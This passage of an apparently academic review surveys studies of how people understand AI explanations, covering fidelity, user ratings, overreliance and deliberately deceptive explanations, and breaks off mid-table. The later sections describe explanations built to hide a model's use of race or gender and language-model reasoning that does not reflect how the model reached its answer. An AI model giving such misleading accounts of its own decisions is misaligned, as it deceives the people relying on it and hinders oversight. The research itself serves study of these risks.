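Before the study, the researchers decided that a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points, or two more mistakes in 20, would matter. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. They found no further drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one as large as ten points. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, because the true difference could be anything from a drop of 15 points to a gain of 2.

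With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So worse explanations mainly reduced how many people learned to predict the AI well. The study also shows that a perfect fidelity score doesn't guarantee understanding, even with a rule as simple as peaks and valleys.

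Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right pattern when asked what the AI used. Nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, as people in *CoAX* did when they added up bars. People who named the pattern didn't always predict well either. At 85% overlap, 17 people named it, but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 answers.

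### What a threshold would mean

Baer and colleagues read the results as a sign of a fidelity threshold between 70% and 100%. If there is one, raising an explanation's fidelity from 55% to 70% wouldn't help users, while a small improvement that crossed the threshold could help a lot. Rankings of explanation methods by small differences in fidelity would then be little help in choosing which method to give people.

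A steady decline to the level of guessing would also fit these accuracies, and is a simpler explanation than a threshold. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points from 100% to 85% overlap, by 8.1 from 85% to 70%, and by 1.9 from 70% to 55%. The first two drops are about equal, and by 70% people were already close to guessing, so accuracy could barely fall further. Testing more levels between 70% and 100% would help to tell the two explanations apart.

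Developers can't use 70% as a target, because it describes how far one highlighted region had shifted and can't be converted into a deletion score or LIME's fidelity. Real methods also make different errors, such as highlighting the right region in some cases and a completely wrong one in others. Every participant had a heatmap, so the study can't show whether poor heatmaps were merely useless or worse than having none.

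### Do people know when they have understood?

User ratings are even easier to collect than fidelity scores. Hase and Bansal asked participants whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict whether participants then correctly anticipated the model's output.

Baer and colleagues found that when heatmaps were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five questions. At lower fidelity, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the link appeared mainly among people who predicted well, though splitting the group this way left few people in each half. Ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were bad, which is when developers most need a warning. At 55% overlap, more than a third of people said they understood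 the AI, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

These ratings covered qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, rather than how well people could predict a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu asked about that in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026). Their 200 participants studied 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had classified as positive or negative, and then predicted its answers for new reviews. The program had odd tendencies, such as classing "Average food at best" as positive. Afterwards, participants rated six statements, including "The system behaves in a predictable manner."

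The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and actually predicting it was 0.05. The two also responded to different things:

- People who saw importance scores as a heatmap felt that the program was more predictable than people who saw the same scores as a bar chart, but they predicted it no better.
- When the researchers made the program partly random, people predicted it less well but felt just as able to predict it.

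Once Schuff and colleagues accounted for other factors, including trust, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it slightly better. People who trusted it more predicted it worse. Trust and the feeling of predictability usually rose together, so their opposite effects may have cancelled out in the simple correlation. The feeling is therefore somewhat informative when the analysis accounts for these other factors, but a developer who sees only a high average rating can't conclude that users understand the system.

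### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Even a good test of prediction may not show how people will use an explanation when making their own decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each was above a certain percentage. It was right about 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four similar plates with known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

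In one experiment, 183 people saw an explanation and the true fat content of a plate of food, and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, which stands in for the real use of a system. In a second experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether the plate was above the fat limit. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

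| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Own decision: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet the people who made their own decisions were better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. A developer who chose the explanation that the system's users preferred would have picked the one that made mistakes harder to catch.

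Buçinca and colleagues conclude that proxy tasks may not predict results in real ones. Preference and trust clearly reversed between the two tasks, and the main results were the same when they repeated both experiments. The conflict is smaller for performance. The two explanations tied in the proxy task and nearly tied overall in the decision task, with averages of about 74% and 73% when weighted for the 75% of recommendations that were right and the 25% that were wrong. However, the proxy task missed the difference between the explanations when the AI was wrong, which matters most if people are supposed to be checking the system.

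The reversal may have happened because people paid less attention to the explanations when making their own decisions. People can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but they can judge a plate of food while barely glancing at the explanation. When the researchers asked another 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely, although 11 people are too few to be sure. The "real" task was also just a judgement about photographs, so it may differ from a doctor's or loan officer's work almost as much as the proxy does.

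### Programs in place of people

Some researchers try to run the same test without human participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* trains a program on the same information that participants would see and measures how often it answers new questions correctly. If the program can't learn the task from an explanation, people probably can't either.

One of its tasks tests Kumar and colleagues' argument that a positive Shapley value doesn't tell people which way to change a feature. A program or person saw a case and its explanation, then had to say whether increasing one feature would raise the model's output. The researchers tested 20 people with each kind of explanation, after 15 practice questions. The table compares these people with programs that had learned from 16 examples.

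| Explanation | Programs | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Curves from a readable model (GAM) | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

The programs correctly identified LIME as the only explanation that helped. They also showed that SHAP didn't help because it contained almost nothing useful for this question, even for a tireless learner. But they overestimated how much LIME would help people. Many participants learned to use it, but others never did.

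The agreement is less convincing for forward simulation. Like Hase and Bansal's participants, the programs did best with LIME, then with anchors, and worst with no explanation. But the programs saw an explanation of each case they had to predict, so with LIME they could read off the answer and, with enough training, reached 100% accuracy. Hase and Bansal had prevented their participants from using this shortcut, and their ranking of LIME above anchors was uncertain.

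The researchers intend these programs for choosing which explanations to test on people, and large differences between explanations did carry over. Others use them as a final measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one program with explanations and another without, and treats the difference in accuracy as an estimate of how useful the explanations are to people:

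simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

Both programs have the same architecture as the model they imitate, so they may pick up patterns that suit that kind of network but that no human reader would notice.

### Language models in place of people

Language models can read written explanations and need no special training for each task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared language models with people at predicting an AI model's answers. The AI model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answer. Other language models and 28 people then predicted how it would answer a related question, first without the explanation and then with it.

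With explanations, the stronger of two language models improved by about 15 percentage points on average and the weaker by about 31. People improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because the human test used only explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, while the language models also judged explanations by two other models. But on the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

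The explanations mostly raised people's confidence, from an average rating of 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, rather than their understanding. Some participants gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not affect the model's next answer. Anyone who had tested only the language models would have expected a large gain in understanding.

Language models can also fail to benefit from explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used them in place of human readers in five experiments on forecasts of a household's electricity use. The models made 2,730 judgements, some with a fluent written summary of the SHAP values. The method that produced the summaries had scored well for clarity and plausibility, but the summaries didn't significantly improve accuracy in any experiment. In one experiment, a summary of a different week's forecast raised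 the models' confidence almost as much as the correct summary did, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model false figures for past weeks, such as very low use in winter. The language models identified 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a summary but only 15% with one, apparently because the summaries described the false figures as if they made sense. Summaries might reassure people in the same way, but the researchers say only a study with human readers could confirm this.

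*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far of language models with people. The researchers tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five human studies, with tasks such as improving a medical model, learning to predict a formula and deciding whether to follow advice about a loan. They compared only rankings, not scores. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means that the language model put the options in the same order as people and −1 means the reverse order.

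They argue that rankings can survive even when scores don't. Two inaccurate thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. Let μ be the human average for an explanation and ε the language model's error. The model is certain to put explanations i and j in the right order if

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

A large difference between explanations, such as the 28 points between LIME and SHAP in the table above, can still be visible despite sizeable errors, but those errors might hide a difference of 6.6 points, like the one between 85% and 100% overlap. In the study on improving a medical model, where the types of explanation overlapped, two of the three Claude models ranked them in an order closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself. In a text version of another study, the language models did so well without help that explanations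 could make little difference.

The average of 0.65 is also less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies ranked only three options, and a random order of three has a one in two chance of scoring at least 0.5. In the study on learning a formula, the human averages were so close (63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%) that the ranking the language models had to match may be partly due to chance. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside tests with people, not instead of them.

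Fifty answers from one language model also vary differently from the answers of 50 people. In the heatmap study, the 69% average combined people who had learned the rule with others who were guessing, and repeated answers from one model may not reproduce that split. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a related problem, the "hyper-accuracy distortion" that other researchers found when they used language models to repeat classic psychology experiments. It proposes the more modest use of reading a language model's reasoning about a survey question to check whether the question is clear before real participants see it. Such a check might have shown that a question about the pattern an AI uses can lead people to describe the coloured areas of the heatmap, as 23 of the 200 participants did.

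## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

A loan officer usually reads an explanation of Alex's score to decide whether to lend, not to predict what the network will do. The explanation can mislead her in two ways, which studies often mix together. If the score is wrong, a plausible explanation may persuade her to accept it. If the score is right but the explanation is bad, she may reject the score, or learn something false about lending and apply it to later applicants.

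In this section, a wrong explanation is one that is false about the case, such as a text that describes fluid in a clear lung. A wrong explanation does not necessarily have low fidelity. If a model misreads an X-ray because it responded to a harmless shadow, a heatmap of that shadow is faithful to the model but draws the doctor's attention to the wrong part of the image.

### Better decisions without better judgement

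Researchers measure overreliance by counting how often people accept the AI's wrong answers. They also need to count how often people accept its right ones. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. Then

accuracy = p · R + (1 − p) · (1 − W)

where p is the share of questions the AI gets right, R is the share of its right answers that people accept, and W is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Say an explanation raises both R and W by ten percentage points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, although they have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same.

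In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that explanations could owe some of their apparent benefits to people following the AI more often. They list eight earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help, and in all eight the AI did better alone than with a person. In such tasks, anything that makes people follow the AI more often makes them more accurate. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

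### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that LIME or one of the researchers had chosen. For logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had written, even where the AI's answer was wrong.

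People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. Those who also saw highlighted words for the AI's answer scored 88%. In all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. People found the researchers' explanations more useful than LIME's but did no better with them.

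These averages combine opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by about 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, but the book review results don't fit that conclusion well. The AI was also wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven logic questions, so a few unusual items could have produced the differences.

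The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see. The workers learned after every answer whether they had been right, and one reported ignoring the AI after following its advice and getting two answers wrong.

Few workers seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 written comments, in which 138 people mentioned using the explanations, 29 of them to read faster and 17 to check the AI's reasoning. In 24 comments, people described a cut-off for the confidence score, such as accepting the AI's answer if its confidence was above 85%. Such a rule is a crude mental model of when the AI fails, which highlighted words don't show. For the reviews, the researchers had adjusted the scores against known answers, so they contained some information about the AI's errors.

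### Doctors with a faulty assistant

Medical staff know their task much better than crowd workers know theirs, so they might be harder to mislead. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 suggestions with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiologists' reports.

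Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations:

| | AI's suggestion is wrong | AI's suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse explanation** | Can reveal the mistake | Can talk people out of a right answer |
| **Better explanation** | Can make the mistake convincing | Can support the right answer |

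Across all cases, the type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The most harmful combination was a wrong suggestion with a mostly correct text, which made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. Such a text might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding.

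Participants tended to agree with the AI when they had a text explanation, even a poor one. As a result, when the suggestion was right but the explanation was bad, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap. The quality of the explanation mattered more for heatmaps than for text. When a better heatmap came with a wrong suggestion, or a worse one with a right suggestion, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. When better explanations came with right suggestions and worse ones with wrong suggestions, participants did best with both text and a heatmap. They were then 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone.

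Participants did not recognise the risk from the text explanations. When they ranked the four versions, 38.9% put the one with text first and 6.7% the one with heatmaps. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate, although the same model made all the suggestions. Most of these differences are only just significant, and the p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons, so the sizes are uncertain. But the danger that a good explanation will lead people to accept a wrong answer is consistent with *HIVE*, where people with heatmaps believed about two thirds of the wrong predictions.

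### A right answer with a wrong explanation

Bad explanations can also do harm when the AI is right. Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested this with bird identification. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong explanations in that study deceived people who knew nothing about birds and led them to rely on the AI inappropriately.

Spitzer and colleagues also tested what people learn from wrong explanations once they no longer have the AI's help. Their 160 participants had to tell apart Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings, which few people can do well. They classified six pictures alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, then six more alone. The AI, GPT-4o, always classified the buildings correctly, but one group saw deliberately wrong explanations. These pointed to things visible in the picture but described features of a different style.

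Finally, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model marked the descriptions. The table shows the average results for each group of 40.

| Help | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| AI's answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
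| AI's answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had the AI's help, people shown wrong explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones. The AI's answers were all correct, so the wrong explanations must have either led people to reject some of those answers or failed to persuade them to accept others. The second is more likely, because people shown wrong explanations did about as well as people who saw only the AI's answers.

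The results do not establish the claim in the paper's summary that wrong explanations also impaired people's later performance. The gap between 72.5% and 63.3% is about half a picture per person in a six-picture test, and it is not statistically significant (p = .085). People given wrong explanations still improved by 11 points over their first test, having just seen twelve correctly labelled buildings.

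There is somewhat better evidence that wrong explanations damaged people's understanding of the reasons for the answers. People who saw wrong explanations scored significantly lower on describing the styles than people who saw only the AI's answers, though not significantly lower than people who saw correct explanations. The right answers may have taught people to recognise each style while the wrong explanations confused them about the reasons. A loan officer could similarly learn to recognise risky applicants from a network's accurate scores and still give them false reasons for a refusal. The harm might have been greater if participants had not been able to open a correct description of each style while they worked.

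### Early successes and early failures

The workers who judged book reviews relied less on the AI after seeing it fail. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested whether it matters when people first see a failure (*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*). They gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos for actions such as cutting a carrot, and asked them to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules. The tool was reliable for four of the rules and unreliable for another four. Some students started with the reliable four and others with the unreliable four. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the relevant parts of a video and what the tool had detected there.

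Students who saw the tool succeed first made significantly more mistakes about the rules, probably because they kept trusting it. Those who saw it fail first made fewer mistakes but later underestimated its accuracy at the things it did well. Both groups had seen the same tool and the same rules by the end, so the order alone changed how they judged the tool.

Explanations did not correct these first impressions, and they made no significant difference to the number of mistakes. When students predicted whether the tool would match new images to a query, they were right 59.9% of the time if they had seen explanations and 60.1% if they had not. Guessing would have given 50%. But the explanations made students more confident in their predictions.

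This order effect also makes other experiments harder to interpret. Bansal and colleagues showed everyone the reviews in a set in the same order, so the order can't explain why people with explanations performed differently from people without them on the same reviews. But if the AI's obvious mistakes came early among the book reviews and late among the beer reviews, that could help explain why explanations had different effects in the two sets.

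### Does a language model's reasoning show how it got the answer?

Language models can fluently explain any answer, including a wrong one, without any intention to mislead. Reasoning models also write out a series of steps before they answer. These steps may not record how the model reached its answer, though it is natural to read them that way. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite several recent results as evidence, including a 2025 paper whose title states its conclusion, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Other work from 2025 and 2026, including *Beyond Semantics*, found that models can reach correct answers through steps that mean nothing to a reader, and that correct steps and correct answers are only loosely correlated. These results show that written reasoning can be unfaithful, but they don't show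 that it always is. It is hard to say how often it is unfaithful, because researchers are still checking whether their measures of faithfulness work, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does for written reasoning. Users of the leading companies' models also usually see only a summary of the reasoning, which may differ from the original.

### People who cannot check the answer

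Palod and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people who can't solve the problem themselves. Their 125 participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a very difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering. Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and judged whether each was right. Half were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

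| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and the one-sided argument made people accept answers whether or not they were right. The table doesn't support this for the reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised both, but it raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points, or about four judgements out of 100. Arguments on both sides look most promising, since they gave people a possible fault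 to consider, but they improved only about seven judgements of wrong answers. The researchers give no significance tests for these differences.

The participants' ratings are better evidence of their mental models. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of DeepSeek R1's own reasoning. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer. People preferred these clear justifications to R1's messy reasoning and mistook them for descriptions of its process.

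People also judged the model's answers less accurately when they found its reasoning helpful. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly in those cases, compared with 66.7% when they did not find the reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they did not. Reasoning that people found unhelpful more often came with wrong answers, so their confusion may have been a useful warning.

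### When the evidence is one click away

In many real tasks, people can check at least part of an answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used on the same page, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

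People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% when given neither, but the type of explanation had no significant effect. Overall, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% followed links to outside sources in earlier studies. Explanations reduced checking somewhat, since 83% of people without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them.

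Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't cause overreliance because people had the evidence at hand. This is plausible, but everyone in the study had the evidence, so we can't tell what would have happened without it. People who were unsure could also choose "do more research" instead of giving a verdict, with no penalty. And with about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a small increase in overreliance.

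Another experiment partly supports this suggestion. According to Palod and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations by language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But evidence can also mislead. In the study by Warren and colleagues, which removed the names of the sources, some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

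### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a theory that could reconcile these results. They argue that people accept wrong answers because checking takes effort and they decide, often unconsciously, that it isn't worth it. In a simplified version, a person checks an answer when

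q · V > C

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, V is what the person gains by catching a mistake, and C is the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and catching a mistake is worth 10 cents. Checking then gains 2 cents on average. If the effort feels like a cost of 5 cents, people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to 1 cent makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes as long to verify as the question takes to answer changes nothing.

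In the first experiment, 340 people had to say which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no difference in small ones (10 × 10), which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes (25 × 25), but found none. Later experiments fit the theory better. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check than a written list of turns ("left, up, right"), and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

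The path worked because anyone can see that it goes through a wall. A person who follows it to the exit has checked the answer. A loan officer can't check a score this way with an attribution, because reading that Alex's late payments took nine points off doesn't show her whether 31 is the right score. Real explanation methods also don't guarantee that every wrong answer comes with a visible error.

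The theory fits much of the other evidence. Workers needed only about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, so highlighted words saved them little effort in checking and made it easier to skip the rest of the text. The logic questions took longer, but refuting a good argument for a wrong answer may be as hard as solving the problem. With the X-rays, the text described what to look for and the heatmap showed where, which may be why the two worked best together. The fact-checkers had the evidence in front of them, but the exam problems were too hard for most people to check.

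But this account was fitted to the results after the fact. None of those studies measured how much effort checking took with and without explanations, and without that measurement the theory can fit almost any result. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are harder to fit. People who could see the pricing formula, and so the reason for its mistake, corrected the price less, so making checking easier helps only if something prompts people to check.

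Making people wait for the explanation is one way to get them to think before they accept an AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

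## Can explanations be made to deceive?

In most of the studies described so far, explanations misled people by accident. But a bank that fears a discrimination claim has a reason to choose whichever explanation sounds best. Several researchers have therefore deliberately built misleading explanations to see how people respond.

### A perfect match that names the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, define a misleading explanation by its effect on trust. Let O(E) be 1 if a person who sees explanation E trusts the model and 0 if not. Let O*(B) be 1 if the model, B, deserves trust and 0 if not. The explanation is misleading if

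O(E) ≠ O*(B)

This covers mistakes in both directions, since an explanation could also lead people to distrust a good model, and it applies whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani determine whether a model deserves trust by showing people the model itself and asking them. Their standard is therefore an informed person's opinion rather than a measurement of the model's accuracy or fairness.

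They prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be misleading in this sense. Their example has two inputs. People think it fair for a model to use x₁ but not x₂, and in the data the two are always equal:

model: B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

explanation: E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The model and the explanation both give 1 when both inputs are 0.7, and both give 0 when both inputs are −0.4. They never disagree, so the fidelity, which is 1 minus the rate of disagreement, is 1. But the explanation names only x₁, which the model doesn't use.

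Collecting more real cases would not reveal this, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in all of them. Someone who could run the model on an invented case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would find out, because the model gives 0 where the explanation predicts 1.

Real features rarely match so perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a looser version for cases where the acceptable features together reveal the unacceptable one, as postcodes may reveal race. An explanation that mentions only the acceptable features can then still have high fidelity.

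### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on bail decisions, in which US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It was a set of if-then rules, so they could show it to people in full. It was right about 83% of the time.

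Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the model's rules or one of three explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Named race and gender | Named jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
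| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The study split 41 people into four groups of about ten, so 9.1% is probably one person out of 11. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still too large to be luck. But the paper's headline figure, that the explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, would be about half as large if two people in the 9.1% group had trusted the model instead of one. The gap between 70% and 88% is about two people, so the study can't show that naming the two popular facts increased trust.

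The students drew sensible conclusions from what they were shown. Those whose explanation mentioned race and gender rejected the model about as often as those who saw its rules. The other two groups saw explanations that left out the main problem, and most of them trusted the model. They did so even though the researchers had correctly warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

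Rules that never mention race or gender gave the same verdict as the model for 98.2% of defendants. If a court used those rules instead of the model, it would detain almost the same people. So even a true statement that a model ignores race would not show that it treats Black defendants fairly, a point the paper does not pursue. To judge fairness, people would need to compare the results for each group.

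### Plausible and implausible highlights

In a much smaller test, *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) used a model that reads short biographies and predicts, partly from gender, whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. Three graduate students saw its predictions with the words that supposedly mattered most highlighted, and thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they saw predictions from two other versions of the model, which also relied on gender but highlighted other words, they thought gender had influenced none of the predictions.

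The students did notice when highlights made no sense. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how well the highlights captured the real reasons for the predictions. They gave the original highlights 3.00. One altered version, which usually highlighted a single uninformative word, got 1.00. The other, which highlighted relevant words such as "medicine", got 2.67. Three students are too few to show how common this is, though they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

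*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) reports a larger experiment with film reviews. The researchers recruited 200 people and removed those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, which left 140. Each person saw 25 reviews that a model had labelled positive or negative, with words highlighted using Grad-CAM, the heatmap method, which also works on text. For some of the reviews, the researchers reversed the model's label and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct.

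The average was 3.74 for honest cases and 3.58 for deceptive ones. The difference is statistically significant, so people as a group did detect something, but it is very small.

It is surprising that people missed the deception, because they had the whole review and could have judged it for themselves. Many may not have read it. Schneider and colleagues removed only people who spent less than five seconds per question, although one review they print has about 120 words. They also had no group that saw reversed labels without highlights. The result may therefore reflect crowd workers' inattention more than how well the highlights deceived them.

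### True facts beside a discriminatory model

An explanation can hide a bias even if everything in it is true. The discriminatory model of Correll and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is an extreme case. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants predicted whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates.

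All this material was accurate, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair. Predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

The group with the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. People in this group were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, and their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least material. Twelve of the 28 people in the group with the least material raised concerns about race or gender, more than in the other groups.

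The results for perceived fairness were weaker. People with the least material rated the model as less fair to different races (3.9 out of 7, against 4.8 in both other groups), but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model used, and only three people got part of it. They saw only eight predictions, so they had little chance of spotting the pattern. No group saw an informative explanation, such as the model's predictions broken down by race, so we can't tell how much one would have helped.

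A well-meaning designer could easily put the same charts on a real dashboard and mislead people by accident.

### Language models that argue for the wrong answer

Language models can write deceptive explanations cheaply. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such explanations change people's minds. The 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The feedback was sometimes deceptive, meaning that it labeled a false headline true or a true headline false.

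| | Effect of a deceptive label | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

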